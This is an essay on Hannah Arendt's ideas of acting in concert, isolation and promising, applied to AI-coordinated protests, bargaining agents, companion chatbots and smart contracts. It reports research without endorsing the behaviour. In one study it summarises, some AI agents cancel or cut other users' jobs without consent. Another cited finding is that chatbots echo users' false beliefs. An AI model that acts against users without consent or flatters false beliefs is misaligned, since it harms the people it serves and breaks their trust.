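Besides helping a group reach a decision, AI systems can find people who want the same thing, tell each of them what to do and when, and settle terms with the other side. If an AI system coordinated forty tenants to withhold their rent, the landlord might see no difference from a rent strike they had organised themselves, since the same payments would be missing. Whether such coordination is also power in Arendt's sense depends on what acting "in concert" requires, and she never listed the requirements.

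### What "in concert" requires

*The Human Condition* supports three conditions:

1. The participants appear to one another as distinct people.
2. Any of them can begin something or change the group's course.
3. They keep together after the occasion has passed.

Arendt distinguished *what* somebody is, meaning his talents and shortcomings, from *who* he is, which others learn from his words and deeds. Without speech, she wrote, there would be "not acting men but performing robots". The distinction matters even in a dispute about a boiler. A database can record that a tenant lives on the third floor and owes £900, but her neighbours need to have dealt with her to judge whether she will hold out when the landlord's letter arrives.

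The condition allows masks and false names, since members of an underground movement hide from the police and not from one another. It also can't require everyone to know everyone else. In a movement of a million people, each may know a few dozen others, who know others in turn.

The freedom to begin or change course matters because people who only carry out someone else's plan multiply that person's strength, much as tools do. Arendt blamed Plato for making this arrangement look like politics. In his *Statesman*, the ruler begins things but doesn't have to act himself, and he no longer needs others to join him "of their own accord, with their own motives and aims". A group can still have leaders, as long as its members can overrule them or walk out together. Soldiers have less freedom than tenants, but the soldiers in Budapest could still change sides.

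Keeping together is the weakest of the conditions, though Markell, in an essay for the Hannah Arendt Center, uses it to distinguish power from action. Strangers who lift a car off a cyclist surely act in concert, even if they all go home a minute later. Arendt would say that their power vanished when they dispersed, which implies that they had some. So this condition shows whether power lasts, which matters because opponents rarely give in quickly.

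Another practical test, which isn't Arendt's, is whether the group could continue if somebody switched the system off. The members should know whom to turn to and be able to rebuild what they have lost. They needn't manage as well as before, since almost any organisation would struggle without telephones, and Menge is right that people need material things to make their ties last. The Egyptian government in effect ran this test on 28 January 2011, when it cut off almost all internet access and mobile phone service. The crowds in Cairo grew anyway, partly because it was a Friday and people could gather at the mosques.

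### A translator and a calendar

Suppose the forty tenants speak six languages, and their organiser uses an AI system to translate the meetings and find an evening when most people are free. The tenants still argue face to face, anyone can propose an alternative, and they will still know one another next winter. If the system fails, a bilingual relative can interpret. This is acting in concert, and the tenants probably have more power than before, because neighbours who shared no language can now discuss the strike.

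The calendar is a slightly harder case. Without it, the organiser would have to knock on forty doors, which might take her a week, but she would find out who is frightened of the agent, who owns a van and who can't stand the man in flat 12. If she uses the software, she avoids the trouble but doesn't learn these things.

In *Twitter and Tear Gas*, Tufekci (2017) argues that many protest movements lost something similar when they began to organise online. She interviewed hundreds of protesters in Istanbul's Gezi Park in 2013 and drew on a survey of more than a thousand participants in the Tahrir Square protests. She compares the internet to the Sherpas who carry oxygen and lay ropes for inexperienced climbers on Mount Everest. The climbers get very high, but they are in great danger if a storm comes. Likewise, organisers can now fill a square using a hashtag instead of six months of preparation,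 but that tedious preparation used to teach people to make decisions together.

Waging Nonviolence's *Is it now too easy to organize mass protest?* (2018) describes Gezi Park as a large protest that lacked the foundations to last. Its participants certainly appeared to one another. Volunteers ran kitchens, libraries and clinics, and many people treasured the memory of strangers helping them after the police used tear gas. Anyone could start something, but the participants found it hard to change course together, a problem Tufekci calls "tactical freeze" and also found in other movements after 2011. They had no leaders and little practice in making decisions together, so they struggled to negotiate or change tactics. The American civil rights movement, by contrast, went from a bus boycott to sit-ins, freedom rides and community-wide campaigns between 1955 and 1964. Gezi suggests that a crowd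 may let anyone start something and still have no one who can redirect it as a whole.

Tufekci doesn't call these movements failures. She thinks it misleading to judge Occupy by the same timetable as the 1963 March on Washington, because the march came after years of organising, whereas Occupy more or less began with its camp in Zuccotti Park. Schneier (2017), in *Book Review*, stresses that on her account modern protests are different but not necessarily less effective. Occupy, for instance, changed the public conversation.

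Later evidence is mixed. Chenoweth found that nonviolent campaigns became less successful after 2010 and partly blamed online organising, which fits Tufekci's argument. But the Hong Kong protesters of 2019, who had no central leadership and coordinated largely through messaging apps and an online forum, moved from marches to airport sit-ins, a general strike and a human chain, and their side won local elections by a landslide. In September 2025, young people in Nepal brought down their government within two days, and thousands then debated on Discord, a chat platform, who should lead the country until elections. Their favourite, the former chief justice Sushila Karki, took office that week after talks with the president and the army.

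So online organising doesn't inevitably lead to tactical freeze. But Hong Kong partly supports Tufekci's argument, because many protesters there had learned from a long occupation in 2014.

### A boycott among strangers

Suppose a platform uses AI to find 40,000 people who are angry about wages at a supermarket chain, and asks each of them to shop elsewhere from Monday. The chain loses money, so the boycotters have leverage. They may still have no power in Arendt's sense, because each of them sees only a button to join and a count of participants.

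The difference matters when the chain offers half the raise its workers wanted. If the boycotters can write to one another, argue about the offer and put a different proposal to everyone, the platform has brought together people who can now act in concert. If only the platform's owner can put a question to all 40,000, he decides in practice what the boycott is for, and the boycotters can't find one another again if he closes the platform.

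Activists in Montgomery, Alabama, also called a boycott at short notice. After the police arrested Rosa Parks in December 1955, the activists handed out tens of thousands of leaflets asking Black residents to stay off the buses the following Monday. That Monday evening, several thousand people gathered in and around a church and decided to continue the boycott. They kept it up for more than a year, with a car pool and regular meetings. A platform can easily replace the leaflets, but it may not bring people together to decide what to do next, as the church meeting did.

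### Agents that bargain for their owners

Some writers hope that AI will do much more than match people. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining took little time or money, a factory and its neighbours could settle a dispute over smoke by private agreement. In practice, the neighbours would have to spend too much of both to find each other, agree on terms and enforce them. *The Coasean Singularity?* predicts that AI agents will dramatically reduce such costs. Obadia (2026), in a thesis for a research programme at the British agency ARIA, envisions agents that can "cheaply mobilise, negotiate, and verify on our behalf".

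Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, makes the case at length in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He imagines a factory that wants to increase its emissions near 10,000 residents. Today the residents would find it too hard to organise, but their agents could form a coalition "in a nanosecond" and name a price, like a digital union. In another example, a developer wants to put up an ugly building. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment she would accept, and software combines the figures into a single offer, which makes it harder for one neighbour to hold out for a huge payment. Krier suggests public vouchers so that poor people can have agents too, and he expects the state to keep enforcing agreements.

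This is a serious challenge to Arendt's enthusiasm for councils, which offer little to 10,000 people who have bad coughs and no time for meetings. But the residents' bargaining position depends on a right that their agents can't create. If the law lets the factory pollute, the residents have to pay it to stop. Krier agrees that somebody must first decide who holds such rights, and he leaves this to existing law and democratic politics. People have often had to act in concert to win these rights.

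The residents don't act in concert when they bargain this way. They don't need to know each other's names, each can change only her own price, and the coalition can dissolve as soon as the factory pays. The factory's managers may notice this. On Tufekci's account, a march impresses a government because it suggests what else the marchers could do. A reader of Krier's essay commented, similarly, that some obstacles are useful because people who overcome them show what they really want. A coalition that formed in a nanosecond would give the managers very little idea of how many residents might block the gates.

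Other tools could help people act in concert. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* suggests that people could share sensitive information with a secure AI intermediary. A warehouse worker, for example, might tell it in confidence that she would join a union if half her colleagues did, and it would reveal the names only once enough of them had said the same. The workers would still have to meet, but they would know it was worth turning up. Employers could use a similar tool to agree on keeping wages down. *Sketches* acknowledges that such technology could do significant harm, and calls speeding it up in general "somewhat fraught".

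### Worse together

Agents are not yet very good at coordinating on behalf of different people. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested up to five recent models in 77 simulated scenarios, in which several users wanted something from a limited resource. Sometimes a single agent served all the users. Otherwise each user had a separate agent, and the agents either could or could not send each other messages. Paliskara and colleagues usually ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement. With Claude Opus 5, the results in three of the four settings were as follows:

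| What the users shared | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that could communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget (4–16 researchers) | Value of completed work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline (4 programmers) | Value of the code added, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A full clinic calendar (17–52 callers) | Urgent patients booked in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

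In the fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked restaurants and trips together, and one person made a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents. When the agents sharing the computing budget couldn't communicate, they achieved only 7% of the best possible result.

Larger groups did worse partly because a smaller share of their agents acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted on the computing budget fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. In the group orders, the special request was nearly always sent to the agent placing the order, but in many runs that agent checked out before the message arrived.

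Agents can also coordinate badly because they are too alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs if they spread their requests well. With a model called Sol, they completed 5.12 on average when all nine saw the same arbitrary number, and 7.25 when each saw a different one. Gemini improved too, but Haiku did not. Arendt thought that action needs people who differ, but she distinguished the uniqueness people show when they speak from "otherness", which even two bricks have. Different numbers give the agents only otherness, so the result is weaker support for her view than it first appears.

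Neither study shows that bargaining between agents must fail. Paliskara and colleagues found remedies for many of the problems. A lead agent helped with the computing budget, and better instructions raised the separate Opus 5 agents' score in the clinic to 95.3%, well above the single agent's original score. *AI Mediators* (2026) argues that mediation should guide the design of AI agents, including those that bargain, so that they serve everyone's welfare. Krier's agents would also have prices to guide them, unlike most of the simulated agents.

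The single agent's success is more awkward for Arendt's admirers, though it wouldn't have surprised her. She wrote that the trouble with one-man rule is that it often works too well. Peisistratus, a tyrant of Athens, was so mild that people compared his reign to a golden age, but he told the citizens to mind their private business while he looked after public affairs. A city that let one capable system manage its clinics, roads and budget might get better results than a city of bargaining agents. But its residents would be no better able to act together, which they would need to do if the results got worse.

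### People who never meet

In the last case, a system directs people who never meet. A woman collects a parcel, a man across town moves a barrier, and a hundred others run similar errands, for money or for a cause they believe in. By evening they have blocked a motorway.

People who carry out errands for an AI system may accomplish more than any committee could, but they don't act in concert. None of them can change the plan, and most don't know what it is. Whoever controls the system comes close to Plato's ruler, who begins things and leaves others to carry them out. Soldiers who share a barracks can at least refuse orders together, but when one person refuses an errand, the system can assign it to someone else.

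People act in concert only while they can consult one another about what they are doing. Otherwise, only the person who runs the system can bring them together, so the ability to do so belongs to that person rather than to the group. Whether the 40,000 boycotters are acting in concert therefore depends on whether the platform lets them consult one another. Krier's residents are not acting in concert, because they have no way to reach one another, at least until somebody gives them a list of names.

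People whose work software coordinates can sometimes begin to act in concert. In August 2016, couriers for the delivery app UberEats went on strike in London over pay. The app sent them around the city one by one and gave them no way to contact each other, so the strikers used the app to order food to their picket line. When a courier arrived, they asked him to join.

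## Does AI isolate people in the way Arendt thought makes them powerless?

The delivery app kept the London couriers apart, but it didn't necessarily make them lonely. A courier could work all day without meeting a colleague and then go home to a large family. In *Ideology and Terror*, a 1953 essay that later became the closing chapter of *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, Arendt argues that people are powerless when nobody will act with them, which can happen to someone with plenty of friends. Studies of AI companions usually measure loneliness, so their results don't directly show whether people are powerless.

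### Isolated, lonely or only alone

Arendt says that I am isolated when I cannot act "because there is nobody who will act with me". A tenant is isolated in this sense if none of her neighbours will join her in withholding rent, even if she goes out with friends every evening. Since power comes from acting together, Arendt calls isolated people "powerless by definition". Researchers therefore can't test whether isolation makes people powerless, only whether something, such as a secret police force or a chatbot, isolates them.

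Loneliness, the feeling that everyone has deserted you, affects the whole of a person's life, and Arendt thought it was sharpest among other people. A lonely tenant might come to every meeting, vote for the strike and pay into the separate account, then go back upstairs convinced that nobody in the building cares about her. She isn't isolated, because she acts with the other tenants and shares in their power.

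In solitude, a person is alone but keeps herself company. Arendt held that all thinking, strictly speaking, is a conversation with oneself, in which the thinker also represents other people in her mind. But someone who argues only with herself remains divided between the two sides of that conversation. She needs the company of people she trusts to become one definite person again, and without it her solitude can turn into loneliness.

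### Tyrants, informers and chess players

A tyrant has reason to isolate his subjects, because they can't resist him if they can't act together. But Arendt thought tyrants generally leave their subjects' work and private lives alone.

Totalitarian rulers destroy private life as well. Arendt quotes a Soviet demand to "finish once and for all with the neutrality of chess". People who play chess for its own sake have a connection that doesn't depend on the party, and she thought a totalitarian ruler couldn't tolerate even that.

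In *On Violence*, Arendt wrote that the effectiveness of terror depends almost entirely on "social atomization", the loss of the ties through which people could act together. Stalin's informers kept people atomized. When the police accused a man, they also threatened his friends and relatives, who rushed to denounce him to prove their own loyalty. Cautious people therefore avoided close friendships even if they had no secrets, because any friend might one day denounce them to save himself. If Arendt was right, informers did at least as much damage by making people afraid of each other as by what they reported.

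People can be isolated even when they are physically together. Arendt compared total terror to an iron band that presses people together so tightly that they seem to merge into "One Man of gigantic dimensions". People cheering at a rally may be isolated if none of them could find anyone to act with on terms other than the rally's.

Arendt thought loneliness had become an everyday experience before the dictators took over. She connected it with being uprooted, which means having no place in the world that others recognise, and with being superfluous, which means not belonging to the world at all. She thought both had troubled modern people since the industrial revolution.

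### Did isolation come before domination?

Arendt thought isolation may be where terror begins, is certainly the most fertile ground for it, and is always its result.

Arendt was bolder about Germany, writing in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* that atomization "preceded the mass movements". Belonging to a class had held people together until the classes broke down after the First World War. Inflation and unemployment made things worse, and the Nazis recruited people who had never joined anything. In Russia, by contrast, Stalin had to create an atomized society by destroying one class after another.

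Later evidence has weakened the claim about Germany. Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017), in *Bowling for Fascism*, used city directories to count 22,127 clubs and associations in 229 German towns in the 1920s. They left out political and religious groups, and almost half of the rest were sports clubs, choirs, gymnastics clubs and animal breeders' associations. They compared these numbers with a sample of Nazi Party membership cards from 1925 to January 1933. In towns with more clubs per head than the median, people joined the party at a rate 27% higher than in the other towns.

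Satyanath and colleagues controlled for religion, the share of workers and the size of the town, which might explain some of this. A town with one standard deviation more clubs per head still had at least 15% faster entry into the party. Clubs might also have flourished in places that already leaned towards the Nazis, so Satyanath and colleagues looked at how many associations towns had in the 1860s. Those numbers were partly a legacy of the democratic revolution of 1848, so they are unlikely to reflect sympathy for anything like Nazism. These older figures also predicted Nazi recruitment.

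Evidence about individuals shows the same pattern. In the university town of Marburg, new party members belonged to more clubs on average than people who didn't join. One of them, the salesman Emil Wissner, was active in two gymnastics clubs and used his position there to win recruits. Satyanath and colleagues mention Arendt among the theorists who blamed the loss of social ties, and conclude that the opposite is closer to the truth.

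But clubs made no such difference in German states with more stable governments. Satyanath and colleagues also cite historians who think that German civic life was weakening after 1930 and that this gave the Nazis their opportunity. They cite a study of Italy, too, in which civic society held fascism back in some elections. The sociologist Dahrendorf (1988) thought totalitarianism tempted people who had lost their place in an old order without finding one in a new one, rather than atomized masses. That is rather close to what Arendt meant by "uprooted", so he may have disagreed with her less than he supposed.

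In The Ideas Letter's *Beyond Arendt and Gramsci*, the sociologist Dylan Riley adds that cooperatives, churches, unions and mutual aid societies had grown massively in Germany and Italy since 1870. He also objects that Arendt reverses cause and effect for Russia, where totalitarian rule produced atomization. Some scholars reply that she never meant to give a causal explanation. Riley answers that her book is full of causal claims, and he seems right, since "preceded" is hard to read any other way. His criticism does not refute the weaker claim that rulers who govern by terror need isolated subjects and will isolate them if they have to.

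The German evidence fits Arendt's concept of power better than her historical account. If power comes from people who stay together, whatever their aims, a party that recruits whole gymnastics clubs should do better than one that recruits strangers.

Loneliness is a poor predictor of tyranny, so even if AI makes people lonelier, tyranny may not follow. Riley remarks that the West already seems to have the isolation and loneliness that Arendt's followers worry about, but not the totalitarian rule that is supposed to result. People with many social ties can also use them to bring a dictator to power.

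### Living with informers

Arendt's claim about informers has better support. In the 1980s, about 1% of East Germans secretly informed on friends, neighbours and colleagues for the Stasi, the state security service. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, examined how this affected people after Germany reunified in 1990. Each Stasi district office ran surveillance in its own way, so neighbouring counties in different districts could have very different numbers of informers for reasons that had little to do with the people living there.

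Lichter and colleagues found that people in places with more Stasi informers later trusted strangers less, were less interested in politics and were less likely to say they would vote. An increase of one standard deviation in informers lowered trust by about a tenth of a standard deviation, a modest effect that lasted long after the Stasi had gone.

By contrast, Hager and Krakowski (2022) found in *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* that Polish communities exposed to secret police officers under communism engaged in less sabotage but were more likely to organise protests. This is nearly the reverse of what Arendt would have expected, because a saboteur can work alone and a protest takes many people. Hager and Krakowski corrected three errors in the article in 2024, so the result warrants some caution.

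East Germans also eventually acted together. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, many of them straight from prayers for peace in the city's churches, and the security forces let them pass. The Berlin Wall fell a month later. Arendt might have answered that the East German government had come to rely more on quiet surveillance than on terror. But that would mean informers can't isolate people as thoroughly as she described without terror.

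AI could make informing much easier, since a government could require the company behind an assistant to report what its users say. But this might do less harm to trust than human informers do. The Stasi's informers betrayed people who knew them, whereas someone whose assistant reports her can stop trusting the assistant and go on trusting her neighbours. The tenants could leave their phones upstairs before a meeting, which is much easier than working out which of the forty is an informer. If every camera and doorbell in the building were recording them, they would have to meet somewhere else.

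### A month with a chatbot

AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, might isolate people without anyone intending it. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, cite earlier studies in which even short-term use of a chatbot made people less lonely. They also cite worries that people will withdraw from others and replace them with chatbots. Both could be true, since an evening conversation with a chatbot may cheer someone up and also replace a phone call to her sister.

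Fang and colleagues, who work at MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they chose. By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less with other people. The researchers point out that they had no comparison group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

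People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, socialised less and became more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how long to talk, averaging just over five minutes a day, with the heaviest user averaging almost 28. Someone whose marriage broke up in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more because of the breakup. Fang and colleagues took account of how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't rule out this explanation.

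The random assignment gives better evidence about the kind of conversation. People whom Fang and colleagues assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own. Both voices seemed to leave people less lonely than text did, but this advantage shrank or disappeared among heavy users. These comparisons are imperfect because they hold time spent constant, even though the type of chatbot affected how long people talked. At most, they can show that one way of using a chatbot leaves people lonelier than another.

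*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared two groups over three weeks. One talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day, and the other played word games. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect on their relationships. After one week and again after two, the chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with others. This counts against the idea that a few weeks with a companion chatbot satisfies people's need for company, but the result may not hold for people who have relied on one for years.

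Surveys can include such people, though they can't separate cause from effect. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but lonely people have more reason to look for such a friend. About 93% had at least one strong friendship in person. Even if everyone else had used an AI companion, roughly four-fifths of those who had used one would also have a close human friend.

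Arendt would have doubted that a chatbot counts as company. She thought people need equals they can trust to confirm who they are. She also noticed that logical deduction is the one thing the mind can do without contact with other people, and quoted Luther's remark that a lonely man "always deduces one thing from the other and thinks everything to the worst". A good friend interrupts that chain of deductions. Fang and colleagues mention research in which chatbots tended to echo users' beliefs, even false ones. A chatbot like that might encourage the lonely man to continue, though one that disagreed with him could do some of what a friend does.

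AI might also make people lonely by taking their jobs. If Arendt was right that loneliness comes partly from being superfluous, this may be a greater danger than AI companionship. An experiment on chatbot use wouldn't detect this effect, because it doesn't change the participants' jobs.

### Who would act with me?

None of these studies measures isolation in Arendt's sense. The measure of socialising that Fang and colleagues used comes closer than loneliness, which is a feeling, because it concerns people's actual ties. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which describes the same experiment, identifies it as a standard questionnaire called the LSNS-6. Respondents report how many relatives and friends they hear from, confide in and could call on for help. But a friend who would drive someone to hospital may still refuse to join her in a rent strike. The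 studies don't report whether their participants voted, went to meetings or belonged to a union, let alone whether AI changed any of this.

AI's effect on isolation could differ from its measured effect on loneliness. Loneliness hurts, so it gives people a reason to look for company, and some will find it in a choir or a political party. Isolation needn't hurt, and people may not notice that they can't act together until they need to. An AI companion that cured someone's loneliness could leave her just as isolated, with less reason to go down to the laundry room and meet her neighbours. So even if an experiment found that AI companions made people much happier, we still wouldn't know how they had affected people's power to act together.

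The sociologists in Marienthal had a better method for this purpose, because they looked at what the unemployed villagers did as well as how they felt. Researchers could run a similar study by giving AI assistants to the members of randomly chosen tenants' associations and not to others. A year later, they could count how many people in each association came to a meeting, and how many were willing to take a risk together, such as withholding a month's rent.

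## Can automatic enforcement do what promises do?

A tenant who withholds a month's rent takes a smaller risk if her neighbours withhold theirs too, so she needs to know whether they will. They can only give her their word, but software could give her a firmer guarantee. If all forty tenants paid their rent into an account that a program controlled, none of them could take the money out early, and she would have less need to trust them. But Arendt thought promises both made people predictable and kept a group together, which kept its power in existence.

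### Promising and forgiving

In *The Human Condition*, Arendt argues that nobody can undo an action, and nobody can foresee where it will lead, because other people respond to it in ways of their own. Forgiving is her remedy for the first difficulty and promising for the second. Because people do both with one another, they don't need a ruler to rescue them from the results of their freedom.

People are unpredictable partly because they can't guarantee today who they will be tomorrow, and partly because they live among equals who can all begin something new. A tenant may mean what she says on Monday but lose her nerve by Friday, or the landlord may offer her a new kitchen. Arendt compared promises to islands of security in an ocean of uncertainty. She thought people who had bound themselves to a purpose could treat the future "as though it were the present", which made them clearly superior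 to people who had promised nothing.

But promises can secure only small parts of the future. When people use them to "map out a path secured in all directions", Arendt wrote, the promises lose their binding power. She doesn't say much about why, but perhaps it is because nobody can know what such a promise will demand. A tenant who agrees to withhold rent until the boiler works knows roughly what she has taken on. If she promised to support every decision the tenants ever made, she would sooner or later have a good reason to break her word.

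Without forgiveness, Arendt thought, a single deed could trap a person for ever, like the sorcerer's apprentice who doesn't know the words that stop the spell. She credited Jesus with discovering the role of forgiveness in human affairs, and she applied it to everyday trespasses by people who didn't know what they were doing, not to deliberate evil. She called revenge an "automatic reaction", which people can expect and even calculate. They can't predict forgiveness, because someone who forgives starts afresh. Punishment is an alternative to forgiveness, since it also tries to end the matter.

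Nobody can forgive herself, or bind herself by a promise she makes only to herself. Arendt also thought that people forgive what someone did for the sake of who she is, and that they can do so out of respect, without love. Suppose one of the tenants panics, pays the landlord and confesses at the next meeting. Her neighbours can take her back because they know her, and she can promise again.

### Forty-one signatures

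Arendt's favourite example of a promise that created power was the Mayflower Compact of 1620. A ship of English settlers had reached Cape Cod, well north of where they had permission to settle. Some passengers recruited in London threatened to "use their owne libertie" because the Virginia Company had no authority there. So the men signed a short agreement to form a "civil Body Politick", make laws and obey them. According to The History Reader's *The Mayflower Compact*, forty-one signed, and any man on board aged twenty-one or over could sign, including the indentured servants.

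In *On Revolution*, Arendt is astounded that these people plainly feared one another yet were confident they could combine. Nobody had granted them this power, and they did not yet have any means of violence to support it. She quotes a statement that none of them would have ventured on the journey "without assurance of the rest". The tenant deciding whether to withhold her rent is in much the same position.

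The Compact was Arendt's model for mutual promise, as opposed to consent to a ruler. When equals bind themselves to each other, they combine their separate strengths into a new power that all of them share, whereas people who consent to a ruler give up their power in return for protection. If forty tenants each sign the agent's new tenancy terms, for example, they have all accepted the same terms but have not promised each other anything.

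The Compact is a less pure example than Arendt needed. Its signers called themselves loyal subjects of King James and promised "all due submission and obedience" to their own laws. More than half the people on board, including all the women, did not sign it but had to live under it. The colony also came to enforce the promise with violence, and in 1630 it hanged John Billington, one of the signers, for murder. Still, the order of events favours Arendt. The settlers could punish him because they had already formed a community that enough of them upheld.

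### Binding people who weren't there

Keenan, in *Democracy in Question*, sees a paradox in founding a free community, because its freedom needs a foundation but a foundation constrains people. If the founders' promise binds later members, it takes away some of the freedom to begin things that it was meant to protect, but if they can drop it whenever they like, it protects very little. Arendt hoped that promising would avoid this problem, because people who promise bind themselves instead of submitting to a ruler. Keenan replies that democracy also always involves sovereignty, violence and rule, which Arendt wanted to keep separate from political freedom.

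*Arendt on the Declaration of Independence* (Hannah Arendt Center, 2013) describes a related difficulty raised by the political theorist Bonnie Honig. People can found a state by promising only if they already share the practice of promising and have learned to rely on it. So their promise can't be the very beginning of their life together, and Arendt says too little about what came before.

Keenan is right that every founding closes something off, but some close off much more than others. Thomas Jefferson suggested that constitutions expire after nineteen years, so that each generation could make its own. Americans can instead amend their constitution, though with great difficulty. Either arrangement leaves later generations freer than a constitution that nobody could change. Arendt had good reason to want them to have that freedom, since she thought promises fail when they try to settle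 the whole future.

Liberato (1997), in *Rethinking the Meaning of Political Stability and Democratic Participation*, argues that a final agreement is the greatest threat to the space in which people speak and act. This goes further than the critics of Habermas who separated promises from contracts. It overstates the difference between the two, because Arendt wrote that "mutual promise or contract" keeps people together. But the need to renew promises partly answers Keenan's objection. When people have to renew a promise, they can also change it, and newcomers can have a say. A program that enforces an agreement automatically gives them no such opportunity unless someone built one in.

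### A rent strike in code

A smart contract is a program that carries out an agreement automatically, for instance by transferring ownership of an item as soon as the buyer has paid in full. SCL's *Blockchain and Smart Contracts* explains that the aim is for the agreement to enforce itself without the courts. The program usually runs on a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep in identical copies so that no single owner can alter it. One of the best-known blockchains is Ethereum, whose currency is called ether.

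The tenants could use a smart contract for December's rent, which is £900 each:

1. They agree on the rules, and a programmer writes them as code. If at least thirty tenants pay in by 1 December, the program will hold the money. Otherwise it will refund everyone.
2. The programmer publishes the code on the blockchain. After that, nobody can change it, including her, unless the code itself allows changes.
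3. Each tenant sends £900 in a digital currency tied to the pound. The computers on the network all run the program, check that they agree on the result and record the payment.
4. All forty tenants pay by the deadline, so the program holds £36,000.
5. When the boiler works again, a heating inspector reports this to the program. The program has no other way to find out. Programmers call an outside source of this kind an oracle.
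6. The program pays the £36,000 to the landlord. If it has received no report by 31 March, it returns £900 to each tenant.

The first rule gives every tenant the "assurance of the rest" that the settlers wanted, and nobody has to worry that a treasurer will steal the money. But the tenants still have to trust the programmer and the inspector. A frightened tenant can also pay the landlord out of her savings, because the program controls only the money she has sent it.

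Suppose one of the tenants loses her job in January and needs her £900 for food. If the money were in an ordinary account, her neighbours could quickly agree to give it back. The program will keep it until the boiler works or March ends, even if all forty tenants want to release her from the agreement. They could have avoided this by adding a rule that twenty-one votes release anybody's deposit. But then they would again be deciding together when to hold one another to their word, and the program would only keep the money more secure.

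### The DAO

In 2016 a much larger group needed to release people from an agreement and had no rule for doing so. That April, programmers launched The DAO, short for "decentralised autonomous organisation", an investment fund without directors that ran on Ethereum. Investors bought tokens with ether and voted on which projects to fund, and the program was supposed to pay out the money. The DAO collected about 12 million ether, then worth about $150 million. Under its terms, the code took priority over any explanation of it in ordinary language.

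The code let investors leave and take their share, but it sent the ether before reducing the investor's balance. On 17 June, somebody exploited this with a second program. Whenever that program received ether, it requested the same share again before The DAO had updated the balance. A cash machine would have a similar flaw if it debited an account only after the customer had finished making withdrawals. The attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million, into a separate fund, where another rule in the code locked it for several weeks.

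In a letter, someone claiming to be the attacker said that he had merely used a feature of the contract and that the ether was legally his. If the code was the whole agreement, he had a point, but few investors thought they had agreed to this. Volunteers used the same flaw to move the remaining ether to safety, while Ethereum's users argued about whether to change the blockchain itself. Some thought it absurd to let a thief keep the money because of a programming mistake. Others thought nobody would trust a blockchain whose users rewrote it when a contract turned out badly.

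An online poll weighted votes by how much ether each voter held. About 87% of the participating ether favoured returning the money, but only about 5% of all ether took part, and the result was not binding. On 20 July, most of the people whose computers ran the network installed new software that moved the ether to a program from which investors could withdraw it. A minority refused and kept the old record going as Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker still had his ether.

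The code had run as written, but people still had to decide together. They were an odd assembly, since one rich holder could outvote a thousand poor ones, but they could argue, propose alternatives, and leave together if they lost. They released the investors from a mistake made unknowingly, which is close to what Arendt meant by a trespass, but they didn't forgive the attacker.

In November 2017, a user accidentally disabled a program that many Ethereum accounts depended on, freezing more than 500,000 ether, then worth about $150 million. Nobody had stolen anything, and the owners asked for a similar rescue, but Ethereum's users couldn't agree on one. The code provided no way to undo the loss in either case, so whether the owners got their ether back depended on what other people were willing to do.

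### Agents that make and enforce agreements

Smart contracts are rigid partly because somebody has to write every condition in advance. AI agents can read ordinary language and take circumstances into account, and companies have begun to use them at every stage of an agreement. In a trial that began in 2021, the retailer Walmart had a chatbot negotiate terms with 89 suppliers, and it reached deals with 64% of them. In 2025 Google announced a system for purchases by AI agents, in which a customer signs a digital record of what her agent may buy so that a shop can check that the agent had her permission. Other companies use AI to check invoices against contracts, or to phone borrowers who have missed a payment and arrange a new date.

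AI agents can also search smart contracts for flaws like the one in The DAO. That helps the people whose money is at stake only if someone on their side finds the flaw first.

Some American car lenders use a device that lets them stop a car from starting when the borrower falls behind on payments. In 2014, a mother in Las Vegas who was three days late with a payment couldn't drive her feverish daughter to hospital because the lender had disabled her car. An AI agent could have enforced the loan more flexibly by answering her call at any hour and switching the car back on. A smart contract could have switched it back on only if its programmer had included an exception for medical emergencies.

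AI could make automatic enforcement considerably kinder, but the lender would still decide how kind. The borrowers would also deal with the lender's agent one at a time, as the tenants do when they each sign the agent's terms. The AI agent's extensions differ from forgiveness as Arendt describes it, because the lender can calculate in advance how many it will grant and what they will cost. It grants them to anyone who fits its policy, not for the sake of the person who asks. A mother with a sick child may reasonably not care about this difference if an extension means her car will start.

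### Does a covenant need a sword?

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote that covenants without the sword "are but words". He thought people who fear one another will break their agreements unless they all submit to a ruler strong enough to overawe them. A smart contract seems to offer the assurance he wanted without the ruler. It enforces its terms without favouritism, and it can take a deposit it already holds without soldiers or police.

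Automatic enforcement is most useful to people who would otherwise not deal with each other. If a buyer in Lagos and a seller in Lima disagree about $200, neither can afford to sue, and they share no neighbours who might shame the one who cheats. Bushansky, in *Smart Contracts*, describes the hope that automatically enforced agreements will make more kinds of transactions possible and more efficient. *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* notes that many early enthusiasts had the larger ambition of reducing people's need for the state's police and courts.

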